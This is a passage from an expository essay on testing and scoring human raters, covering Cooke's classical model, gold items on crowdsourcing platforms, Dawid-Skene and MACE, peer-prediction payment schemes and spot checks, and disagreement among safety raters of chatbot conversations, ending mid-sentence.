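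That correction is valid only if the employer selected people the way the researcher assumes. In many validity studies, called concurrent studies, researchers test existing staff, whom the firm usually chose by some other method, such as an interview. If interview scores correlate only 0.2 with test scores, then even a firm that hired just the top tenth of interviewees would have staff whose test scores were about 98% as spread out as the applicants'. A correlation of 0.33 among these staff would need almost no correction, and applying the correction from the previous example would wrongly raise it to 0.50.

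Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had often made this kind of mistake by applying large corrections to concurrent studies. They recommended against correcting such studies without credible evidence about the spread of scores. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed this in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. How much the correction matters depends on how closely the original hiring method resembled the test. If the interview and the test correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.2, the spread of test scores among staff would fall to 77% of the spread among applicants, and leaving out the correction would underestimate how well the test predicts job performance. Other critics objected that the new estimate for mental ability did not account for job complexity.

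Range restriction does not explain every fall in the table. The new figure for work samples comes from a 2005 meta-analysis by Roth, Bobko and McFarland, which used newer studies than the older estimate. They found an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable performance ratings.

The new ranking is a poor reason to replace a trial grading task with an interview. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the professional society for industrial psychologists, highlights that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor. But the results are averages over many kinds of job, and supervisors' ratings may favor people who also interview well. Neither the averages nor the ratings are much help in predicting who will notice a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's reply. A firm can find out by checking its graders' later work, provided it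 allows for range restriction or admits a few applicants who scored below the pass mark.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Some experts estimate things that nobody can check for years, such as the chance that a volcano will erupt. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model for these cases and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert first answers a set of questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well.

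For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time and above the 95th percentile equally often, so the range between them is a 90% interval. Suppose the true value falls outside the interval on five of ten questions. If the expert's probabilities were well calibrated and the questions were independent, the number of misses would follow a binomial distribution with a probability of 0.1 per question. The chance of five or more misses would then be about 0.16%, so the expert is almost certainly overconfident.

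Cooke's accuracy score also uses the 50th percentile. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*ᵢ, with the observed shares, *s*ᵢ:

*D* = 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of questions, and a bin with no answers adds nothing to the sum. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a *D* at least this large, which the analyst calculates from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the overconfident expert has 2, 3, 2 and 3 answers in the four bins, *D* is 10.6 and the score is about 0.014. An expert with counts of 0, 5, 4 and 1 scores about 0.68. The chi-square approximation is rough with only ten questions.

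An expert could do well on accuracy by giving very wide intervals, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a range that covers all the experts' answers, with a margin at each end, and measures how far the expert's distribution departs from an even spread over that range. The formula is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *w*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the fraction of the range that bin *i* occupies. On a range from 0 to 100, percentile estimates of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while estimates of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions.

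An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information. If the overconfident expert always gives the narrower intervals, the product is about 0.016 for that expert and 0.15 for the other, so the second expert gets nearly ten times the weight despite being much vaguer. The analyst can also set a minimum accuracy score and give no weight to experts below it.

Researchers test the weights by calculating them from some of the test questions and applying them to the rest. Clemen did this for 14 studies in 2008, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that the procedure was biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly gives that expert more weight in predicting the answer to that same question. In 2017, Colson and Cooke reported that when they divided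 the questions in many different ways, performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times.

The later result is good evidence that scores on some test questions predict scores on others. But both analyses tested the weights only on questions with known answers. An expert who is well calibrated about last year's measurements might be badly calibrated about a rare eruption, and cross-validation would not detect this. The result's relevance depends on how closely the test questions resemble the ones the panel was assembled to answer.

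### Rare targets

Even when each question in a test resembles the real work, the test can mislead if its mix of questions differs from the mix in that work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who seldom found a tool stopped looking sooner.

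Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that in many of these misses, people had pressed "absent" by mistake, out of habit. When they let participants correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test in 2009 with X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search, and people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

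The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a separate session where half of the images showed cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers. They also knew that this session was a study, so the lower miss rate could reflect the higher share of cancers, the radiologists' awareness of being studied, or both. A declared test in which half the items are positive may therefore overstate performance in ordinary work for either reason.

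Airports use a remedy called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports or misses the threat, a message explains that it was fictional. This makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags, and records how many threats each screener finds. Screeners may learn to recognise the projected images, a weakness the method shares with Houston's blind samples.

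Many tests for raters contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, since this measures both kinds of error with few questions. Suppose a rater misses 7% of the harmful replies on such a test and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 95% of the rater's flags are then correct. If only 100 of 10,000 replies at work are harmful, a rater with the same error rates would catch 93 of them but would also flag 495 harmless replies, so only 16% of the flags would be correct. Someone whose flags are usually wrong is likely to become more reluctant to flag. If the miss rate then rose to 30%, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, 30 harmful replies would get through instead of seven.

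The rise may be smaller for raters who read every reply to the end, because they cannot stop searching early as someone scanning a picture can. An employer can find out by mixing harmful gold items into ordinary work at about the natural rate, but this is slow. If one reply in 100 is harmful, a rater must judge 2,000 replies to see 20 harmful ones, and with a true miss rate of 30% the estimate would still have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

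Adding gold items more frequently gives a quicker estimate of the miss rate, but it probably also makes raters more vigilant. With 400 harmful gold items among the 10,000 replies, nearly 5% of what the rater sees would be harmful. The measured miss rate would then apply only while the extra items remained. If the employer removed them after a good result, harmful replies would become rare again and the rater would probably miss a larger share of them.

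## Gold items on crowdsourcing platforms, 2008 to 2021

Examination boards and crime laboratories employ staff who hide test items and follow up failures, but employers who recruit raters online often have nobody to do this. On Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005, requesters post small tasks for a few cents each, and anonymous workers choose which to do. In *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011), the computer scientist Panagiotis Ipeirotis wrote that effective wages of $1 an hour or less were common. He called the site a "market for lemons" because requesters cannot tell good workers from bad and so have little reason to pay good workers more.

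Checking work by hand quickly becomes impractical. *Markerless Motion Capture in the Crowd* (2012) describes a project that paid workers to track movement in video. The researchers at first reviewed every submission themselves, but this took too long, so they had several workers do each task and used the median answer. Many workers, however, clicked at random or marked a single frame and submitted it. The researchers finally introduced a screening test that a computer could score by comparing a worker's 270 points with an expert's.

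In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues showed that cheap labels could be good enough for research. When workers rated the emotions in news headlines, the average of about four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's. Snow and colleagues also used items with known answers to estimate how often each worker was wrong, and gave more accurate workers more weight. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) report in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* that a similar weighting by Ipeirotis and colleagues raised accuracy in categorising films from 95% to 99.8%.

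Snow and Ipeirotis applied their corrections after the work was finished. CrowdFlower, which recruited workers through Mechanical Turk and other sites, used gold items to remove careless workers during the job. It later became Figure Eight and then part of Appen, which still offers much the same procedure.

### A quiz, then one gold item per page

Under the default settings described in Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, a worker must first pass a one-page quiz made up entirely of gold items. Every later page of work contains one gold item, and Appen's *Quality Management* explains that workers do not know which one it is.

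The requester chooses the minimum accuracy. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), which recruited people through CrowdFlower, set it at 70%. Under the rules in Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings Quality Control*, a worker who falls below the minimum at any time has to leave the job, and the platform disregards all of that worker's answers and collects replacements from other workers. People who fail the quiz are not paid and cannot try again.

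The later gold items make up for much of the weakness of a short quiz. The table assumes a minimum of 70%, a constant true accuracy for each worker, and a running score that includes the quiz.

| Worker's true accuracy | Passes the ten-item quiz | Still working after ten pages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 96% |
| 80% | 88% | about 70% |
| 60% | 38% | 10% |

If half of applicants answer 90% of questions correctly and the other half answer 60% correctly, the weaker group makes up 28% of those who pass the quiz and about 10% of those who remain ten pages later.

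Gold items can lead to few removals when workers have already passed a demanding entry test. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took a test in marking the names of diseases in medical abstracts, and 145 passed and went on to do some work. Gold items in that work led to the removal of only one person, after 24 abstracts. That worker's average F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly marked diseases, was 0.62, while workers who completed more than ten abstracts averaged 0.77. The entry test probably kept out most of the weak workers, although a lenient cut-off for the gold items would also explain why only one person was removed.

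### What makes a good gold item

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold items per job. They should look exactly like the ordinary items, and anyone who follows the instructions should be able to answer them. If two answers are defensible, the requester should accept both. Each item also needs a written explanation, which the platform shows to workers who get it wrong. If too many workers get gold items wrong and contest them, the platform pauses the job so that the requester can correct the items.

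Appen also advises requesters to balance the answers, for example by using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. Le and colleagues tested the effect of this with 255 workers who judged whether a shop's search results matched what the customer wanted. The correct label for about 83% of the results was "not matching". The researchers varied the share of gold items with that label from 8% to 84% across five groups of workers.

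The majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group where 47% of the gold items were "not matching", compared with 85% in the group whose gold items most resembled the real mix. Individual workers' average accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the gold items came closer to that mix. However, a worker could have scored 83% by answering "not matching" every time. This worker would pass a 70% cut-off on gold items that matched the real mix, but would score 47% on the balanced set and have to leave.

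The strongest reason to balance gold items is to detect workers who always give the same answer. The evidence that balance also improves the majority vote is weaker, because Le and colleagues ran each version only once and only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the training. Balance has a drawback when the target is rare, because it can make raters more vigilant than they would be in ordinary work.

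Good gold items are expensive. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues write in *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) that hired experts usually make them by hand, which is slow and prone to error. Appen shows each gold item to a worker only once, so the supply of gold items limits how much each worker can do. With 50 gold items, a worker sees ten in the quiz and the other 40 on 40 pages, which also contain 360 ordinary items. A requester who wants three answers for each of 10,000 items would therefore need at least 84 workers. Repeating gold items would remove this limit, but workers can learn to recognise them.

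The design rules can also conflict with each other. A gold item needs a clear answer, but some ordinary items don't have one, so gold scores can overstate accuracy, just as easy seeds do. Appen's *Test Questions* links to instructions for turning answers in which the platform has high confidence into gold items. This makes the problem worse, because workers tend to agree on easy items, so the resulting gold items are likely to be easier than average. They may also repeat an error that most of the workers made.

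### Programmatic gold

In 2011 David Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower proposed a cheaper method, which they called programmatic gold. Staff look through completed work for common mistakes, then write rules that a computer uses to put the same kinds of mistake into items known to be correct. For example, a program could change two digits of the phone number in a correct business listing. The requester then knows, without asking an expert, that the right answer to "Is this number correct?" is "no".

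A firm that grades chatbot replies could make gold items by changing a dose of 5 mg to 50 mg in a correct reply. One such rule can produce thousands of gold items, so workers need not see the same one twice. The firm can also choose rules that test for mistakes workers tend to overlook. It can include some unaltered replies to balance the correct and incorrect ones.

The method tests only for errors that somebody anticipated. A grader who notices a dose ten times too high may still miss a dangerous combination of drugs. The program can also leave clues that an item is a test, such as a number in a different format. If the original item contains an error, the supposed answer will be wrong.

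Altering an item can sometimes produce a known answer even when the task is a matter of opinion. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, participants judged which of two rules was more plausible. The researchers included test questions in which both rules had the same conditions in a different order, so a careful reader should have had no preference. Such a question can detect careless reading, but it can't show whether the person's other preferences are sensible. Firms that collect preferences between chatbot answers have the same difficulty.

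### How many gold items to use

Every gold item takes up time that a worker could spend on an item whose answer the requester needs. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance between gold items and other items in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), for tasks in which people estimate numbers, such as prices. In the simplest version of their model, each answer differs from the true value by the rater's bias, which is the same on every item, plus a random error with variance σ².

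Suppose a rater answers *L* items, of which *k* are gold. The requester estimates the rater's bias by averaging the errors on the gold items. If the random error in each answer has variance σ², this estimate has variance σ²/*k*. The requester then subtracts the estimate from the rater's other answers. Each corrected answer contains both its own random error and the error in the estimate, so its variance is σ²(1 + 1/*k*).

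The rater's other *L* − *k* answers are for items whose true values the requester wants to know. If *m* raters share *n* of these items equally, each item receives *m*(*L* − *k*)/*n* answers. Averaging them divides the variance by that number, so the expected squared error for each item is:

error = (σ²*n*/*m*) × (1 + 1/*k*) / (*L* − *k*)

Only the last part depends on *k*. Adding gold items reduces 1 + 1/*k*, because the requester can estimate the bias better, but it also reduces *L* − *k*, because fewer answers remain for the real work. Setting the derivative to zero gives *k*² + 2*k* − *L* = 0, so *k* = √(*L* + 1) − 1, which is close to the square root of *L*. For *L* = 100, this gives 9.05, and the best whole number is 9.

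A requester does not need to match this number exactly. With 100 items per rater, using five gold items instead of nine increases the squared error by only 3%, using 20 increases it by 7%, and using one or 50 increases it by about two-thirds. On CrowdFlower's default settings, a worker who answers 100 items, including the quiz, sees 19 gold items, and a worker who answers 1,000 sees 109, where the formula gives 31. In both cases the error is about 6% higher than at the optimum.

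The extra gold items may still be worth having, because the formula assumes that a rater's bias never changes and so leaves out the benefit of noticing that somebody has stopped trying. It also doesn't cover decisions about whom to remove. The best number of gold items rises if raters differ in random error as well as bias. For such raters, Liu and colleagues found that *k* should be roughly √(3*L*) when the numbers are large, and their more exact formula gives 15 gold items out of 100.

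### Using the ordinary answers as well

The calculation so far uses only the gold items to judge a rater. A joint model estimates the raters' biases and the unknown values together, so it also uses the ordinary answers. If one rater's prices are usually $5 above everyone else's for the same products, the model can detect the difference without any true prices. Like the Rasch model, it cannot detect an error that all the raters share, so it needs gold items mainly to set the overall level.

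Liu and colleagues showed that the best number of gold items per rater then falls to about *L*/√*n*, so each rater needs fewer gold items as the number of unknown items grows. This result assumes that there are as many raters as unknown items and that the requester assigns items at random. With 1,000 unknown items and 100 answers per rater, three gold items are enough.

This saving depends on the model's assumptions being correct. Liu and colleagues simulated raters who had biases and analysed their answers with a joint model built on the assumption that they had none. The best number of gold items rose to almost half of the items each rater answered. Even then, the joint model was less accurate than the method that uses only gold items to assess raters.

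Raters err in different ways on different tasks, so it can be hard to choose the right model. Liu and colleagues analysed a dataset in which 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household goods, and all the students tended to guess too low. In another, 386 people predicted the points difference in 245 American football games. They had no common bias, but some were much more erratic than others. A model that corrected only for bias worked well on the prices, while one that allowed only for differences in random error did better on the football. A requester can use gold items to find out which kind of error is more common before relying on a joint model.

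### Hidden and visible gold

Snow and colleagues kept their gold items hidden. CrowdFlower instead told workers immediately when they missed one and explained the right answer. Researchers call this visible gold, although workers still cannot identify the item before answering it. Visible gold trains workers as well as measuring them, whereas hidden gold only measures them. Workers who see the supposed answer can object if it is wrong, but they can also warn others about the item.

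Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested visible gold on a task where workers may be tempted to stop early. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in an image, and each of the 140 images contained one to 14 faces. The researchers scored each face by the overlap between the worker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. Without gold items, the average score was 73.7, and workers did worse on images with more faces.

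The researchers first tried to make the pay fairer or the tasks more equal in size. Paying in proportion to the number of faces reduced the score to 69.1. A low base payment with a bonus for each correct face reduced it to 59.5, perhaps because workers did not trust the requester to pay the bonus. Having workers take turns improving the same image reduced it to 55.6. Dividing the faces into small tasks did not help either. Visible gold was the only method in this first round that improved the work.

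| Use of visible gold | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7 |
| All at the start | 75.5 |
| One task in five throughout | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then one task in 20 | 75.7 |
| One task in five, with bonuses instead of warnings | 74.7 |
| Frequent at first, with retests, bonuses, removal and a running score | 79.3 |

The three basic schedules produced almost the same average accuracy, but accuracy changed differently over time. Workers who saw gold items only at the start, or not at all, became less accurate as they continued. Workers who kept seeing gold items stayed about as accurate. Offering bonuses for good work did not have a significantly different effect from warning workers that poor work would exclude them from future tasks.

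In the most successful version, a banner showed workers their current accuracy and whether they qualified for a bonus. A worker who failed a gold item received another one next. After three failures in a row, the system removed anyone whose overall accuracy was also too low. This version scored 5.6 points above the baseline, about 7.5% higher. Most of the improvement over the other kinds of visible gold came on images with many faces.

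The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the gain. Some of the gain may also have come from weak workers leaving rather than improving, because many people left the visible-gold versions after a few tasks. The baseline contained no gold items, so the study does not show that visible gold works better than hidden gold. The participants had already qualified for this kind of task, and feedback might help beginners more.

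### Testing proven workers less often

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested workers less often as they completed more tasks. Up to the 50th task, gold items came at positions in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on). After that, one task in 20 was gold. Over 100 tasks, a worker saw 11 gold items, compared with 20 on the regular schedule. In the improved version, workers who failed a gold item were tested more often.

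Other systems choose each test by how much the requester would learn from it. *Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) describes an online quiz that measures what its users know while collecting new answers from them. At each step, the system chooses between a question with a known answer, to learn more about the user, and a question whose answer it needs. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes two more systems. CrowdDQS selectively gives workers gold items to find and remove poor performers. Its developers reported that it needed up to six times fewer answers than a system that spread the questions evenly and took a majority vote. iCrowd gives gold items to workers for whom it has no suitable question.

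Testing less often saves money but delays the discovery that a good worker has become careless. If a worker starts guessing and gets half of the gold items wrong, the first failure comes after ten tasks on average when one task in five is gold, and after 40 when one in 20 is. A requester could test infrequently and, after a failure, recheck the worker's recent answers, as examination boards do with an examiner who fails a seed.

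In 2021 the survey found that commercial platforms did not support the more complex task-assignment methods. Toloka, a platform run by the Russian company Yandex, could update a worker's skill score from gold items and block anyone whose score fell too low. The research systems mostly handled questions with a fixed set of answers, and choosing the best question for each worker could take a lot of computation.

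### The case against fixed cut-offs

A fixed cut-off removes honest workers as well as careless ones. Under the 70% rule, about 12% of workers whose true accuracy is 80% fail the quiz. Another 22% fall below the cut-off at some point during the next 40 pages, mostly in the first ten, so about a third of these workers lose the job. Each new gold item is another chance to fall below the cut-off through bad luck, and early mistakes lower the score more because it is based on so few answers.

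An applicant may also fail a screening test because the instructions are new, and improve with practice. For this reason, *POQue* (2022), which asked people to interpret events in stories, did not use a special entry test. It gave workers feedback instead and kept those who later did good work. It still excluded beginners, because it admitted only people with at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% acceptance rate.

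*Cicero* (2018), a system in which workers discuss their answers with each other, divided its training instructions into short lessons, each with a question and feedback. Its developers had found that filtering workers by their gold scores was ineffective because it did not teach them the complicated rules. Workers who scored too low could repeat the training a limited number of times, with the questions in a different order. Some who passed on a second attempt may have remembered the answers, so a requester who allows retries should use new questions if possible.

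Requesters can also pay people for taking the test, as *Markerless Motion Capture in the Crowd* recommends. This attracts more applicants, compensates those who fail, and makes it fairer to set a longer test.

Another remedy is to keep weaker workers for easy items. Abraham and colleagues analysed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal platform. The best workers were much more accurate than the worst on hard items, but barely more accurate on easy ones. This is partly because the researchers counted an item as easy if few workers got it wrong. They also treated the majority answer as correct. But the items covered a wide range of difficulty, so a requester who removes every weaker worker may lose many useful answers. The researchers proposed starting with all workers and giving the better ones more weight if an item turned out to be hard.

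Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, replaced the cut-off with a ranking that allows for luck in the test. For a task with two possible labels, they score each worker by (2*w* − 1)² − 4*v*, where *w* is the share of gold items the worker got right and *v* is the estimated variance of that share. On a ten-item test, nine correct answers give a score of 0.60 and seven give 0.07. Without the 4*v* term, seven would give 0.16. The method then adds workers in order of rank and chooses the group with the highest total score divided by the square root of the group's size.

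This removes the need for an arbitrary pass mark, but it does not help less skilled workers keep the job. In all of Li and Liu's experiments, the method chose fewer than ten people, and their combined answers were about as accurate as those of much larger groups, sometimes more accurate. A requester with plenty of good workers may therefore be right to exclude honest but weaker ones. If the job is too large for the best few to finish, it is more practical to train the others or give them the easier items.

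## Scoring raters without known answers, and the dispute over disagreement

Many tasks cannot have gold items because nobody already knows the answers. An employer can still score raters by having several of them judge the same items, because careful raters tend to agree with each other more than careless ones do.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The best-known method was designed for medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. The algorithm has four steps:

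1. Guess the answer to every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each rater, which shows how often the rater gives each label to items of each true kind.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters whose tables show fewer errors.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the results no longer change.

Suppose three graders judge whether a chatbot's reply is correct. In the current tables, the first grader's accuracy is 0.9 and the other two have an accuracy of 0.6. The first says "yes" and the others say "no". If the reply is correct, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is incorrect, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With even prior odds, the algorithm calculates a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8 that the reply is correct, even though two of the three graders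 said "no".

The algorithm also estimates how common each answer is. If only 20% of replies were correct, the same three answers would leave "yes" and "no" equally likely. When the algorithm next updates the tables, it counts each probability as a fraction of an item. If correct and incorrect replies were equally common, this reply would add 0.8 of a right answer to the first grader's record on correct replies and 0.2 of a wrong answer to the record on incorrect ones.

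The algorithm must estimate the graders' accuracies from their judgments, which can take many rounds. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". If these graders judged thousands of replies, half of them correct, the first would match the majority vote 82% of the time and the others 76%. After one round, the algorithm would give the disputed reply only a 31% chance of being correct. It would take six rounds to raise that estimate above 50%, overruling the majority, and many more to bring it near 80%.

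### What an error table reveals

Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes a project in which workers classified websites for advertisers, from G (suitable for everyone) to X (pornography). He compared one suspicious worker with nine others who had labelled the same sites. The algorithm produced this table for the worker:

| True category | Worker answers G | Worker answers X |
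|---|---|---|
| G | 99.947% | 0.053% |
| X | 99.153% | 0.847% |

The two rows are almost the same, so this worker's answer gives almost no information about the site. The overall error rate would hide this. If 85% of sites are G and 15% are X, a worker who always answers G is wrong only 15% of the time. An honest worker who labels 80% of each kind correctly is wrong 20% of the time and looks worse.

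The error rate can also make a useful rater look bad. The chief executive of AdSafe, an advertising company, was stricter than the standard and labelled 80% of G sites as PG and all PG sites as R. With a mix of 85% G sites and 5% of each of the other kinds, the error rate would be 73%. But the errors are regular, so an employer can correct most of them. Every site this rater labels PG is G. Only the R label is ambiguous, because half the sites that get it are PG, so after correction only 5% of all sites would be wrong.

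Ipeirotis therefore scores workers on how much uncertainty remains after this correction. A worker who gives everything the same label scores 0, and one whose labels leave no doubt scores 1. With the mixes of sites above, the honest 80% worker scores about 0.22 and the chief executive about 0.81.

Dawid and Skene's model needs many answers from each worker to estimate that worker's error table reliably. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) identify this as the model's main weakness in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality*. With four possible labels, each table contains 12 separate probabilities, so a worker who labels 20 items supplies, on average, fewer than two answers for each. Some later models reduce the problem by grouping similar workers and pooling their data.

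The model also assumes that raters make errors independently. If most raters make the same error, the model, like other joint models, treats their answer as correct. It would then give the one careful rater a poor score unless a few gold items revealed the mistake.

### MACE

In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) proposed a simpler variant, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. In this model, a rater either gives the true answer for an item or ignores the item and follows a personal habit, such as always choosing the first label. A rater's competence is the probability that they don't follow the habit. With four labels, the model needs four numbers per rater instead of 12. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that people who try are always right.

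"Learning Whom to Trust with MACE" tested the MACE model on three language tasks with expert answers. The table shows how strongly three scores correlated with raters' true accuracy. One score is Cohen's kappa, averaged over each rater's pairings with other raters.

| Task | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Which event came first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
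| Which meaning a word has | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

These are the results for the best version of MACE, which starts by assuming that most raters either try hard or don't try at all. A version without that assumption reached only 0.44 on the third task. MACE improved the final answers much less than it improved the ranking of raters. On the first task, its answers were 93% accurate, compared with 90% for a majority vote, and on the third, both were 99% accurate.

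Hovy and colleagues also warned against deleting raters who disagree with the rest. Deleting the rater who disagrees most always raises agreement, even if that rater was right, and an employer could repeat this until only one rater was left. MACE avoids this by giving weak raters less weight instead of removing them.

People can still use MACE's scores to delete raters. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, asked crowdworkers to judge from a tweet how long its author would stay in a city. In each batch, they repeatedly discarded the worker with the lowest MACE score until chance-corrected agreement reached 0.6. They had recruited a diverse group because people of different ages and educational backgrounds interpret the tweets differently, and the procedure may have removed some of those differences. It also guarantees that the remaining workers agree, so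 the final agreement of 0.68 is weak evidence that their labels are right.

### Paying people by comparing their answers

Dawid and Skene's algorithm estimates how accurate raters are but gives them no reason to try. Peer prediction schemes pay each rater according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever their answers match, so they could earn the maximum by both giving the same answer to every item. Later schemes subtract the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate from the raters' answers to different items.

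Suppose a firm pays each grader $1 per reply multiplied by the difference between the graders' agreement rate and the rate expected by chance. Half of the replies are correct, and two careful graders are each right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of replies, and chance agreement is 50%, so each earns an average of 18 cents per reply. If both always say "correct", agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, and they earn nothing.

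But they could also agree to call a reply correct whenever it is longer than average. If half of the replies are, the graders always agree, chance agreement is still 50%, and each earns 50 cents per reply without reading any of them. They don't need to discuss this first, because length is an obvious thing to judge by.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proved that this weakness is unavoidable when the scheme uses only the raters' reports and its designer does not know in advance what pattern honest answers will follow. An easy signal such as length could follow the same statistical pattern as careful judgements. The scheme would then have to pay the same for both, and every rater would be better off using the easy signal because it takes less effort.

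They recommended spot checks. A trusted person marks a random sample of the items, and the employer pays raters for matching those marks and a fixed amount for all other items. In the example, a careful grader would match the trusted marks 80% of the time. A grader who judges by length would match 50% if length is unrelated to correctness. Under the same formula, the careful grader earns 30 cents more on each checked reply. If reading a reply carefully takes effort worth 5 cents, the firm needs to check only one reply in six to make that effort worthwhile, whatever the other graders do.

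Adding peer prediction to the unchecked replies makes the problem worse. Graders who all judge by length would earn 32 cents more on each of these replies than graders who all read carefully. The firm would have to check about 60% of replies before graders would be better off all reading carefully. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, no existing peer prediction scheme needs fewer checks than spot checking alone.

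Spot checks have another advantage over gold items. The employer can choose them at random after the work is done, so raters cannot recognise them and they are no easier than the rest of the work. Gao and colleagues cite a large class that successfully used such a system for three years while students graded each other. In some of the peer prediction experiments they cite, people answered truthfully, but in one they colluded on uninformative answers.

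In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected that the result depends on a fixed payment for each item. An employer who multiplied the payments by ten could check a tenth as many items and give raters the same incentive. Xu and colleagues instead ranked raters by score and paid higher-ranked raters more. In their simulations with 50 raters, at a moderate level of effort, an employer would have to spot-check around 50% of items to motivate raters as well as several peer prediction schemes did, and more than 60% to match the two simplest.

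However, in these simulations, raters who made no effort answered at random, so they had no easy signal to agree on. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks have one. For example, raters can judge whether a chatbot's answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true. For that kind of work, Gao and colleagues' objection still holds, and an employer who can have an expert check some of the answers should probably pay for that.

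### The perspectivist objection

Expert checks and models such as Dawid and Skene's assume that each item has one right answer. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this assumption in their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, arguing that disagreement between raters is often information about the item, for example that a sentence is ambiguous. Researchers who later developed this view, called perspectivism, argue that people disagree on questions of offence, safety or taste partly because they have different experiences, and that a dataset should record the range of opinion.

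If raters can reasonably disagree, gold items and agreement scores can both penalise good raters. Raters fail a gold item with a disputable answer if they disagree with the person who wrote it, and they fail an agreement check if their opinions are unusual. AI developers who hire raters for agreeing with their researchers risk rejecting good raters in the same way.

Minority views can disappear even without a filter. If 20% of people find a reply harmful, a panel of three raters has a 51% chance of including none of them. A majority of the panel will call the reply harmful only 10% of the time. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo and others, 2023) notes that most projects use only three to five raters per conversation.

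In the smaller of the two collections in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement that it was unsafe. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts verified the label.

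The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% the reverse. A rater who always agreed with the majority would therefore match the experts on only 66% of items and fail a gold test with the 70% pass mark common on crowdsourcing platforms. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may be applying company policy more strictly than the public would. They may also notice dangers that most people miss, and the labels alone don't show which explanation is right.

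### Whom the filters remove

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their figures before and after the removal show who these raters were:

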